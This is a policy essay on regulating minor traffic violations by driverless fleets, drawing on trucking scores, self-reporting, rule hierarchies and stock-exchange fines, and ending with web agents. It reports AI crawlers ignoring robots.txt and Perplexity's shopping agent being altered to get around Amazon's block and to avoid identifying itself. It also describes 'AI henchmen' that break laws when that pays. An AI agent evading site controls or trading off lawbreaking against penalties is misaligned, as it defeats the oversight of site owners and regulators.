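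It would be better to keep counting the old version's violations until the new version has driven far enough to show a difference. If the old version made one illegal turn every three million miles, the regulator would expect three in nine million. If the update had changed nothing, the chance of seeing none over that distance would be e^(−3), or about 5 percent. So nine million miles without an illegal turn, which the fleet would take about eight weeks to drive, would be reasonable evidence that the update worked. The regulator could then stop counting the old illegal turns towards escalation, but keep them on file in case the fault returns.

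A fleet could drive for years without meeting another large blackout, so even 100 million ordinary miles would reveal almost nothing about how it would cope with one. SFMTA has asked regulators to make companies test their emergency plans with city agencies, both in planning exercises and on the road. Passing such a test is probably the best evidence a developer can offer that its fleet can handle rare situations.

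### Scoring trucking companies

The United States already records violations by companies that run large numbers of vehicles. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking and bus companies, uses roadside inspections, crash reports and investigations to decide which companies to look at first. Its *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) describes seven categories, including unsafe driving, tired drivers and badly maintained vehicles.

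In the unsafe driving category, each violation has a severity from 1 to 10, depending on how closely it is linked to crashes. Recent violations count more than old ones, and those older than 24 months don't count. FMCSA adds up the weighted violations and divides the total by the number of trucks, with an adjustment for companies whose trucks drive unusually far.

Suppose a company with 50 trucks has three recent violations and four old ones, each with a severity of 5. If a recent violation counts three times as much as an old one, the total is 3 × 5 × 3 + 4 × 5, or 65. Dividing by 50 trucks gives a score of 1.3. A company with 500 trucks and the same violations would score 0.13.

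FMCSA then ranks each company from 0 to 100 against others with a similar number of violations, where 100 is the worst. A typical freight company above the 65th percentile for unsafe driving may get a warning letter or an investigation. For passenger companies the threshold is the 50th percentile, because their crashes tend to hurt more people. Inspectors can also put a truck or driver out of service at the roadside until somebody corrects the problem. In the worst cases FMCSA orders the whole company to stop operating. If that happens to a driverless truck company, California's DMV can immediately suspend its permit.

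FMCSA also explicitly defines a pattern. When its investigators check a company's records, certain violations count against the company only if they appear more than once and in at least 10 percent of the records checked. Other violations, such as using a driver known to have failed a drug test, count the first time. The same distinction would suit driverless cars, since some violations, such as driving into an ambulance, are serious enough to act on the first time.

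The scores predict crashes fairly well. In FMCSA's 2014 test, companies that exceeded the threshold in at least one category later had a crash rate 79 percent higher than companies that exceeded none. This supports using the scores to choose which companies to investigate, but it doesn't show that the letters and investigations improved anyone's driving.

Trucking companies complain that the scores depend on where they drive, because some states inspect and cite far more than others. FMCSA looked into adjusting for this but decided it wouldn't help identify dangerous companies. Safety advocates worry that companies report their own mileage and can lower their scores by reporting more. Truckers have also struggled to get mistakes removed from their records, although this is improving. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) announced a fairer correction process in April, and every state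 had adopted it by October, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA's DataQs revisions now implemented nationwide* (2026). States must now meet deadlines and explain in detail why they refuse a correction. California offers developers no similar process for correcting a notice of noncompliance.

FMCSA is slowly moving toward a larger reform. Its *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) combines 959 violations into 116 groups, so that a company's score would no longer depend on how many ways an inspector writes up the same problem. It also replaces the 1-to-10 severity scale with a choice of 1 or 2. Several trade groups objected that this would blur the difference between mild and serious violations. FMCSA replied that the exact weight mattered less than whether a violation had occurred, and that the companies the new method identifies have a crash rate 10 percent higher than those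 the old method identifies. The agency rejected a more sophisticated statistical model recommended by the National Academies of Sciences, partly because it was too complex. The old scale was still in use in June 2026, and FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* (2026) described the overhaul as still pending.

Much of this would transfer to driverless fleets, especially dividing the number of violations by exposure and grouping violations that have the same underlying problem. One part that would not transfer is giving older violations less weight. That makes sense for a trucking company, whose drivers and managers change over two years, but a driverless fleet's two-year-old violation is as informative as a recent one if nobody has changed the relevant code.

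Ranking companies against each other would be worse. When bus companies asked FMCSA to compare them only with each other, it refused because 1,963 companies were too few for a stable comparison. California has only a handful of driverless developers. One would always rank last, even if they all drove well, and the best of a bad group would escape attention. A fixed limit on violations per million miles would be fairer.

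### Who sees the violations?

A count of violations includes only those that someone notices and reports. If police officers start reporting 60 percent more of the illegal turns that happen, the count rises from 20 to 32 even though the driving hasn't changed.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) divides violations that inspectors find during an inspection, such as worn brakes, by the number of inspections. Speeding is often the reason for the inspection, so FMCSA instead divides speeding violations by the size of the fleet and how far it drives. An illegal U-turn can also be the reason for a stop, so a regulator should divide those violations by miles driven. The rate per mile can still rise because police have begun to enforce the rules more strictly, which is one reason to compare fleets in the same city over the same months.

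Complaints cover the whole city but depend on people being annoyed enough to call. Cameras are more consistent, though each covers only one place or one kind of violation, as Austin's school bus cameras do.

The blackout shows how much each source can miss. SFMTA found reports of 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Of the 42 incidents, 32 came from calls to 311, the city's non-emergency line, seven from calls to 911, and only three from bus and tram operators, though SFMTA's controllers remembered hearing about more than they had written down. Waymo's logs contained 1,593 stops, or about 38 for each incident the city knew of. That ratio overstates what the city missed, because many of the stops were probably too brief or harmless for anyone to report.

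The company's records had gaps too. Waymo knew of two cases of first responders moving its cars by hand, but the city had documented at least four. A regulator who relied on either source alone would have miscounted the incidents.

### What companies must report

Until this year, the DMV learned about stranded driverless cars from the news and social media, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Developers with a deployment permit must now send it two quarterly reports that help measure how often problems occur. One gives the miles each car drove in autonomous mode, which are needed to calculate a violation rate. The other lists immobilisations, including how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once.

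A stop counts as an immobilisation only if the car is in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and needs a person to retrieve or drive it. At most about 64 of the 1,593 stops in the blackout would qualify, and probably fewer, since Waymo's retrievals included cars parked out of the way. A car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove off by itself would not appear in the report.

The Public Utilities Commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more, which would fill much of this gap, but San Francisco can't see it because Waymo treats it as confidential. In January 2026 the company refused to reveal even the total for the blackout, calling it a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded it, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Waymo published the figure later that month but kept its claim over other data. The city wants the commission to reject such claims for stops on public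 roads. The city has the better argument, because anyone on the pavement can see a stalled car, and reporting when and where it stalled seems unlikely to reveal a secret.

The California DMV requires regular reports on collisions, immobilisations and the miles each car drives, but not on traffic violations. Its count of illegal turns, for example, therefore depends on how many the police happen to see. The DMV can ask a developer to list all incidents of a certain type, but it has to suspect a problem before it would know to ask.

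### Paying less for owning up

Companies will not report their own violations if the punishment is as heavy as it is for violations the police catch. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a violator who cares only about money will report if the penalty for reporting is slightly lower than the expected fine for keeping quiet.

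Suppose the fine is $500 and officers catch one violation in ten. A company that reports nothing then pays an average of $50 per violation, so the state could charge $45 for each one the company reports. A company whose fleet committed 1,000 violations would expect to pay $50,000 if it reported none and $45,000 if it reported them all. Breaking the rule would remain almost as expensive as before, and the state would no longer have to spend money looking for the reported violations. The reports would also help a software regulator, because 1,000 records are much more useful than 100 for finding a fault.

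Any discount for self-reporting has to cover every consequence of a report, not just the fine. California has no fine for an illegal turn, so a developer there would mainly worry that a long list of violations might lead to a restriction. The DMV could promise that self-reported violations won't count towards escalation unless the same fault continues after an agreed date. Without such a promise, developers that report their violations would look worse than those that conceal them.

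Even an honest developer will miss some violations. If a car fails to detect a "no U-turn" sign, its log will record an ordinary turn. These are the mistakes a regulator most needs to hear about. Developers could find some of them by comparing their cars' routes with a city's list of restricted turns, but only if the list is accurate.

A less honest developer could leave violations out deliberately, or define them so narrowly that few qualify. What happened to Cruise should discourage this, but the DMV still needs a way to find unreported violations. It could have police quietly note the violations they see, then compare those with the company's next report. If officers noted 50 illegal turns and the company reported 40 of them, its reports probably cover about 80 percent of the total, so 1,000 reported turns would suggest a real number of about 1,250. If the company had reported only five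 of the 50, the DMV would have good reason to open an investigation.

The officers would have to withhold their notes until the company had filed its report. California's procedure prevents this because the developer gets a copy of every notice. The DMV could instead run the check with its own observers at a few intersections each quarter, without telling developers which ones.

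## Should some minor violations be excused?

A regulator that learned of every illegal turn would have to decide how many to punish. Police have never had to make that decision for human drivers, because they see few violations and ignore many of the ones they see. An officer who notices a car doing 68 where the limit is 65 will usually let it go, and many drivers who are stopped get only a warning. A driverless car records its speed and position for the whole trip. If the DMV used those records to penalise every small breach, it would hold the car to a standard that no human driver has ever had to meet.

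### Why police let things go

Officers have limited time, and a driver three miles an hour over the limit doesn't justify spending much of it. Legislators also write traffic rules more broadly than they need to, since a simple rule is easier to apply than one with many exceptions. The legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt pointed out in 1985 that neither the drafters nor the enforcers of such rules expect full enforcement. Officers also feel sorry for people, since a ticket can cost someone a day's wages, and a parent who rolled through a stop sign with a screaming baby in the back may learn from the mistake without one.

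Only one of these reasons, the breadth of the rules, applies fully to software. Records make violations easier to find, and a company backed by Alphabet doesn't need sympathy. Officers can also treat a person's lapse as a one-off, but a software fault will probably recur.

Discretion isn't always fair to people either. In *A Few Bad Apples?* (2021), the economists Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello found that Florida Highway Patrol officers often lowered the speed on a driver's ticket to just below the point where the fine jumps, but did this less often for minority drivers than for white ones. A developer's treatment shouldn't depend on how the local police feel about autonomous systems. A regulator that wants to excuse some violations should therefore announce in advance which ones and why.

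### Four reasons for crossing a double yellow line

The grounds for excusing a minor violation have to depend on why it happened, which an officer often can't see. The table lists four explanations for the same act.

| Kind of violation | Why the car crossed the line | What its records would show | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | A delivery truck had stopped in the lane | The truck, a wait, and a clear oncoming lane | Excuse it |
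| Customary | Drivers there always straddle the line to leave room for parked cars | Other cars doing the same | Warn, then enforce the rule or change it |
| Mistaken | The software took a solid line for a broken one | A broken line where the street has a solid one | Notice, with a date for the correction |
| Chosen by design | Overtaking a slow car saved 20 seconds | A correctly detected line and a lawful alternative | Order to change the design, and a fine |

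*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports an argument by Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, that road rules can conflict. His example is a truck blocking the lane. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but shouldn't obstruct traffic either. A human would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do so too. Penalising this would encourage developers to leave the car where it is, blocking the traffic behind it. But if trucks unload on the same street every morning, the operator could choose another route, so after many crossings the manoeuvre no longer looks necessary.

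Exceeding the speed limit to keep pace with traffic is the usual example of a customary violation. In 2014 Dmitri Dolgov, then lead software engineer of the Google project that became Waymo, told Reuters that its cars could exceed the limit by up to 10 miles an hour when the surrounding traffic did, because driving more slowly could be dangerous. The evidence for this is mixed. David Solomon's 1964 study of American rural highways found that cars moving much slower than other traffic crashed more often. A 1997 study by Craig Kloeden and colleagues at the University of Adelaide found no clear increase in risk for slow cars on city streets, while the risk of an injury crash doubled with each 5 km/h above the 60 km/h limit. The argument therefore has some merit on a busy freeway but very little in town. It also gets weaker as fleets grow, since driverless cars that keep to the limit will slow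 the cars behind them.

A warning is a reasonable first response to a violation that is customary among human drivers, because they seldom get anything worse for it. But the regulator shouldn't keep issuing only warnings indefinitely. If it thinks the custom is dangerous, it should enforce the rule. Otherwise, it should ask the legislature or the city to change the rule.

Drivers rarely escape a ticket by saying they misread a sign, since anyone could say that, but a developer can often prove from an autonomous car's records that the car misread one. That proof is a good reason not to fine the developer for a first mistake. The fault is still there, though, and a developer that doesn't correct it should lose this leniency.

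Violations that somebody designed deserve the least tolerance. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars whose driver-assistance software could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour when it detected no traffic or pedestrians nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes that this had caused, and a human driver was supposed to be supervising. Many people roll through stop signs without being penalized, but a company that writes the habit into its software decides for tens of thousands of cars at once, after taking time to weigh the benefits and risks. Deterrence theory assumes this kind of calculation, so a regulator can reasonably start with a sanction stronger than a warning.

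It is sometimes hard for outsiders to tell whether a violation was a mistake or a deliberate choice. Waymo has not explained whether the San Bruno U-turn resulted from a misread sign or a deliberate trade-off, and Ludwick wouldn't discuss particular incidents. Software that learns from recordings of human drivers can also pick up bad habits that no engineer intended, but a developer who knows about such a habit and leaves it in the software is choosing to keep it.

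### Making the cars more assertive

Ludwick told Bindley that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", and that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco because overly passive cars get in everyone's way. Residents had noticed the cars' behavior. One saw two Waymos change lanes in formation in a tunnel, and a pedestrian was startled when a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he cleared its front bumper. Bindley also describes a Waymo that changed lanes without signalling. Bindley's article includes a second-hand account of a rolling stop, but Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully.

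Much assertive driving is legal. A car that takes its turn promptly at a four-way stop is both assertive and lawful, which benefits its passengers and other drivers. Ludwick's point about passive cars is also a good defence of passing the truck, but it doesn't explain the missing signal, since signalling would have delayed nobody. "Assertive" is too vague a word for a regulator to approve or forbid, so the regulator would do better to ask the developer which rules its software may break and under what conditions.

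### Putting the rules in order

Researchers have developed precise ways to answer that question. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) proposes giving the car a ranked list of rules, with safety at the top. Each rule has a score for how badly a planned path would break it. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), for example, a car that strays one metre over the lane divider can score 1 against the rule to stay in its lane.

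A car might have three rules, in this order: avoid collisions, stay on its side of the line, and don't waste time. It is behind the stopped truck and has two safe options.

| Option | Collision | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | None | 0 metres | 60 seconds |
| Pass the truck | None | 1 metre | 10 seconds |

The software compares the options one rule at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The options tie on collisions, and waiting avoids crossing the line, so the car waits. It would wait even if the delay were an hour, because no amount of delay outweighs a higher rule. If the developer instead ranks avoiding delay above not crossing the line, the car crosses immediately, even if the truck is about to leave.

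*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a planner that chooses which rule to break when it cannot follow them all. In one scenario, the car could avoid a collision only by changing lanes, so the planner broke the rule against crossing a dashed line. In another, stopping was enough, so the car stayed in its lane and broke the minimum speed rule.

Exceptions can make the order less rigid. The developer could let the car cross the line after 30 seconds if the oncoming lane is clear. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of this research, describes a system by Manas and Paschke that adds layers of exceptions to basic traffic rules, so a monitor can determine whether an exception justified a violation. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which turns parts of Britain's Highway Code into a computer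 program, treats some violations as excusable and attaches penalties to the rest.

These methods make a developer's priorities easy to inspect, but somebody still has to choose them. They also require software that represents the law, and some software doesn't. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test of 20 systems from research institutions at a national competition in China, in which real cars drove among simulated traffic while a monitor checked for violations. The results suggested that many systems treated other road users mainly as objects to avoid, without representing who had priority. A car like that might cut in front of someone with the right of way whenever there was room. These were competition entries, so the result may not hold for commercial taxis.

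### Does a good safety record offset small violations?

Complaining about an illegal U-turn can seem petty when the car that made it hardly ever hurts anyone. Waymo estimates that over 271.3 million miles to June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent (0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77). It estimates that crashes with serious injuries or deaths were down 95 percent.

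Waymo counts every crash it must report to the federal regulator, regardless of fault. It compares them with police records from the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The human figures exclude freeways. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, which favours Waymo, its injury crash rate would still be about 74 percent lower than the human rate.

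An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, gave similar results. It found that Waymo's robotaxis had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68 percent. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The reduction varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) puts it at 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco.

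The comparison is with all drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones, so it doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with careful drivers. It also supports only Waymo, because other developers don't publish the mileage researchers would need to calculate their crash rates.

For minor violations, a more serious problem is that the figures omit most of the harm these violations do. Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car, which matches how police records count vehicles. If a Waymo stops in a traffic lane and two cars behind it hit each other, the total excludes that crash. It also excludes delayed ambulances and blocked buses. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026) draw on their experience running safety programmes at Lyft to argue that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. In *As Waymo Works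 to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, Maxwell (2026) reports that a CNN investigation found Waymo's cars had disrupted emergency responses and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

Even a perfect safety record wouldn't cancel out an autonomous car's minor violations, just as a surgeon who saves hundreds of lives still has to pay parking tickets. Offsetting them would make sense if breaking minor rules helped make the cars safe, but an illegal U-turn on an empty street doesn't prevent crashes.

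The record does matter when a regulator chooses how severe a sanction to impose. At the average rates above, human drivers would have had about 103 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars over the 33.3 million miles those cars drove in California in the third quarter of 2026. The real difference could be smaller, because the rates come from several cities and don't cover freeways, and some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed home. Still, suspending the whole fleet over parking tickets would probably get people hurt. Ordering the company to stop its cars from making an illegal turn, or keeping them away from one junction, would preserve nearly all the safety benefit.

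### The case for strict compliance

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for want them. The proposal concerns software that does office work on a computer, and its most urgent examples involve governments, so it doesn't apply directly to cars. But the paper also warns of "AI henchmen", agents that weigh the penalties for breaking the law and break it when that serves the people they work for. A taxi that makes an illegal turn whenever the time saved is worth more than the expected fine fits this description fairly well.

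One argument for the proposal is that if software reliably obeys the law, the state needs fewer investigators and so has less reason to look through private records. That matters for cars that film the street and store people's journeys. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that the law has more legitimacy than a developer's own values because elected legislators made it. When Waymo decides that its cars may cross a double yellow line, a private company is making an exception to a public rule without giving the city's other residents a vote.

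Strict compliance also makes cars easier to predict. The startled pedestrian in Bindley's article preferred Waymo's cars when they followed traffic law strictly. People crossing in front of a driverless car can't make eye contact with a driver, so they rely more on the car following the rules.

O'Keefe and colleagues don't ask for perfect obedience. They think it is much more important for an AI agent to refrain from murder than from jaywalking, and that a duty to obey literally every law may be too burdensome. Their answer to when an agent should be able to do something it predicts may be unlawful is "probably not 'never'". They leave open which laws an agent should have to obey, and whether to excuse a driverless taxi's minor violations depends mostly on that.

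A critic of *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, an earlier post by O'Keefe, argued that if a law is obviously a good idea, an AI that does what people want will follow it anyway. O'Keefe replied that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously obey the law than among ones that ignore it. O'Keefe's argument is more convincing for traffic, because the passenger wants to arrive quickly and the people on the bus behind aren't the taxi's customers.

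### Rules written for imperfect enforcement

One argument against strict enforcement is that nobody wrote traffic law for a machine that detects every violation. In a 2013 experiment, Lisa Shay and colleagues recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers to write software to issue speeding tickets for it. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers all had the same speeds and limits, but the law didn't specify how long a driver must speed before it counts as a second offence, because police officers had never needed to know.

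Perfect enforcement can also prevent bad rules from improving. The legal scholar Bart Custers argued in 2023 that legal systems need some disobedience to develop. For example, American traffic engineers often set speed limits using the speed that 85 percent of drivers stay below, on the theory that most people choose a sensible speed for the road. If every car kept exactly to the posted limit, engineers would lose that evidence, and a limit that was too low would appear to suit everyone.

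Supporters of strict compliance can reply that quiet tolerance keeps bad rules in place too. If police ignore a silly rule except when they want an excuse to stop somebody, most voters will never be annoyed enough to demand its repeal. Openly changing the rule would be fairer. But legislators are slow, and they can't foresee every situation that calls for an exception. Until they act, cars that follow the rules exactly will be stuck behind delivery trucks that block their lane.

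Separating compliance from enforcement resolves much of this disagreement. A regulator can expect a developer to design its cars to obey traffic law, with a short list of published exceptions, without punishing every lapse. The arguments about legitimacy and predictability concern how a company designs its cars, while the harm from perfect enforcement comes mainly from penalising every deviation, however brief or harmless.

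### Exemptions, warnings and better rules

A written exemption is the best solution for a necessary violation that happens often. Britain's Highway Code, for example, already allows drivers to cross a solid white centre line to pass a stationary vehicle when it is safe. Such an exemption should also apply to human drivers, who face the same obstacles and would reasonably resent a privilege for robots.

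The law could allow a defence of necessity in situations too rare to write into the rules. The developer would have to show that obeying the rule would have done more harm than breaking it, that the car had no lawful alternative, and that the company hadn't created the problem itself. The burden of proof should fall on the developer because it holds the records. California's permit rules come close to this by accepting designs that break traffic rules to make people safer. But waiting behind a truck may be safe and still block the street, so a defence limited to safety wouldn't cover passing it illegally. Arguing over each violation would also cost more than the ticket, so the regulator should decide once for each type of manoeuvre and publish the result.

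Warnings suit customary violations and first mistakes, provided that each one sets a date after which a repeat brings something worse.

Sometimes the rule itself should change. Since 2023, California police have been allowed to stop a jaywalker only if there is an immediate danger of a collision. Legislators made this change partly because officers had enforced the old rule unevenly. Records from driverless fleets could help cities find other rules that need changing. If the cars have crossed the same line ten thousand times without a near miss, the city has a good reason to repaint it. But if cyclists have had to brake hard to avoid the cars, the line should stay and the developer should change its software.

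## Can graduated sanctions work for software agents?

Few software agents carry an identifier like a driverless car's number plate, and private companies write many of the small rules that agents break. Stock exchanges have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because programs send many of their orders, and the exchanges already have mild, escalating penalties for minor mistakes.

### Small fines on stock exchanges

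American stock exchanges discipline their own members, the firms that trade on them directly, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Formal discipline is slow because the exchange has to prepare charges, offer a hearing and promptly report the outcome to the SEC. That is far too much work for a minor violation such as one mislabelled order.

SEC Rule 19d-1(c)(2) lets an exchange adopt a minor rule violation plan. The exchange lists the rules it considers minor and can fine a firm for breaking one without bringing a formal case. If the fine is $2,500 or less and the firm doesn't contest it, the exchange can report it in a quarterly summary.

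The SEC's *Texas Stock Exchange LLC; Order Declaring Effective a Minor Rule Violation Plan* (2026) approved such a plan for a new exchange in June. The plan covers violations such as answering a request for trading data late or failing to mark an order as a short sale, which is usually a sale of borrowed shares. The exchange must send the firm a written statement of the rule, the violation and the fine. The firm has at least 15 business days to contest the fine, which turns the matter into an ordinary disciplinary case. If the firm pays, it gives up its right to a hearing.

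Fines often rise with repetition. *Notice To Members 93-42*, which FINRA's predecessor issued in 1993, dealt with market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell a share. A firm that set its two prices too far apart generally got a letter of caution for the first violation in 12 months. The next two violations could bring fines of $1,000 and $2,000, and after that the firm faced a formal complaint. This is a small enforcement pyramid, with the middle levels that California's procedure for driverless cars lacks.

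A later schedule, which the exchange NYSE American filed with the SEC in 2022, sets fines of $1,000, $2,500 and $3,500 for successive failures to meet its registration requirements. The New York Stock Exchange raised its own maximum for minor violations to $5,000 in 2019, according to the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of a Proposed Rule Change* (2019). Exchanges can set fines above $2,500, but they then lose the simpler reporting.

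These plans also avoid excessive fines when one software fault causes many violations. The 1993 notice counted each day of excessive price gaps as one violation, however many quotes the firm had sent that day. The Texas exchange can treat similar violations as one if they came from a single cause that the firm has corrected. If a program failed to mark 3,000 short sales in one afternoon, fines of $2,500 each would total $7.5 million. Once the firm fixed the program, the exchange could instead fine it at most $2,500 for all 3,000 orders. This gives the firm a strong reason to find the cause quickly.

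### Why the exchanges can do this

Every order on an exchange comes through a registered firm. A trading company that isn't a member has to go through a broker that is. Under the SEC's market access rule, that broker must have controls that stop faulty orders before they reach the market. Exchanges offer their own controls, but a firm that uses them is still responsible for compliance. PolicyRisk's *NYSE Speeds Up Brokers' Safety Nets on the Floor* reports that a 2025 New York Stock Exchange filing includes this condition.

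Brokers and exchanges send the details of each order to a shared database called the Consolidated Audit Trail, so regulators can trace the order from the firm to the final trade. If a firm rewrites its trading program, the new version still trades under the firm's name, so the firm's past violations still count.

The fines are probably only part of what deters firms. A large trading firm can easily afford $2,500, just as Waymo can afford a parking ticket. But if a firm keeps getting fined, the exchange can bring a formal case and eventually expel it, and the firm can't go on trading there under another name without registering again.

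The procedure also depends on cooperation. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, can ask a firm to sign a letter accepting a minor violation and a fine of up to $2,500, but only if the firm doesn't dispute what happened. This is quick when the audit trail already shows what happened. It would be much less useful to a website owner who suspects that an agent sent a burst of requests but can't prove whose agent it was.

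### Charging for messages

Exchanges can also charge for behaviour that is harmless in small amounts, such as sending orders that don't lead to a trade. In 2012 Nasdaq introduced a fee for members that sent more than 100 orders for each one that led to a trade. Orders far from the current market price counted more heavily, and those very close to it didn't count. Members paid half a cent for each order above the limit, or one cent if their ratio was over 1,000. Suppose a firm sent 10 million weighted orders in a month and 50,000 led to trades, a ratio of 200. The limit would be 5 million orders, so the firm would pay half a cent for each of the other 5 million, or $25,000.

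Canada's experience suggests that such charges change what programs do. Its market regulator began charging for messages in April 2012, and the economists Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that message traffic fell by about 30 percent. The gap between buying and selling prices widened by about 9 percent, which made trading more expensive for other people. Some of the lost traffic had evidently been useful, because fast traders can offer better prices when they update them constantly.

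A website could charge agents in the same way. In 2025, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the web, began testing a system that lets sites charge AI crawlers a small fee for each page. A charge works well where the harm is the load on the server. It wouldn't help a site that wants to keep agents off certain pages.

### How often do agents ignore a website's rules?

Nobody can give a single violation rate for agents on the open web, partly because many don't identify themselves. The best figures are on whether crawlers (programs that collect pages in bulk) obey the requests in a site's robots.txt file.

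TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, reported that the share of AI bots' requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.3 percent in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has an interest in publicising the problem. The share would also rise if more publishers used robots.txt to exclude bots and the bots behaved as before, so the increase doesn't prove that the bots became less obedient.

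Taein Kim and colleagues at Duke University ran a better test in 2025. They changed the instructions in their university's robots.txt files and watched how 130 self-declared bots responded over 40 days. The bots were less likely to obey stricter instructions, and crawlers for AI search engines rarely checked the file. A request in robots.txt can't work even as the lowest level of an enforcement pyramid if the crawler never reads it.

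It is often unclear whether an agent has broken a rule at all. The standard for robots.txt is written for crawlers, and it states that the file doesn't grant or refuse permission to enter a site. Google says that its programs generally ignore the file when a user has asked for a page. Ignoring the file is reasonable if somebody asks an agent to read one article, since a person with a browser wouldn't check it either. It is less reasonable if the agent opens 5,000 pages to compare hotel prices, because that puts the same load on the site as a crawler would.

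Terms of service are clearer because they are at least meant to be binding, but they are long, and each site writes its own. A small breach of them led to the most important American court case about agents so far.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, and Amazon said Comet's assistant didn't.

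*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity's chief executive, gives Amazon's account of the dispute. In November 2024 an earlier Perplexity feature was placing orders through accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, and Perplexity agreed to stop using agents in its store until the two companies reached terms. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's assistant shopping there, in what looked like an ordinary Google Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to make the assistant identify itself. When Perplexity refused, Amazon blocked the assistant, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got around the block. Amazon complained again in September. The letter, dated 31 October, gave Perplexity until the following Monday to comply.

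Perplexity publicly accused Amazon of bullying. In its view, an assistant acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that Perplexity had declined to use a distinctive "user-agent string", the short text that identifies a browser to a website. Amazon wanted the string to recognise and block the assistant, which gave Perplexity a reason not to provide one.

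Amazon had also escalated in steps against Perplexity, from a request to a block and then a formal demand. In November 2025 it sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026)). About a week later, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit put that order on hold (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

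On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order. The hacking law applies to whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without permission. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the browser, on the user's machine, contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool.

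The judges were also reluctant to interpret a criminal law broadly. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes their concern that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access.

Amazon asked for a rehearing. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported the request and complained that the ruling left "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026)). On 10 September the court let the ruling stand, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the district court, where Amazon can pursue its claims, but the assistant may shop in the meantime.

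The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Amazon could win on other grounds, such as a tort claim. The ruling also depends heavily on where the software runs. If Perplexity's own servers had opened Amazon's pages, the court might have decided differently. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that companies avoid direct connections between their servers and the sites their agents use. A company can therefore reduce its legal exposure by changing how its agent is built, without improving the agent's behavior.

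### Who should answer for the agent?

At least three parties can influence what an agent does. The developer trains the model. The company that deploys the agent, which may be the same firm, writes its standing instructions, gives it tools and sets how fast it can send requests. The user tells it what to do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "many-hands problem", because each party can blame another when something goes wrong.

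The Ninth Circuit's answer, for the purposes of one statute, was the user. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's terms are likewise addressed to customers who use or allow an agent, not to a company like Perplexity. Amazon could suspend those customers' accounts, and the appeals court noted that Amazon remains free to set terms for them.

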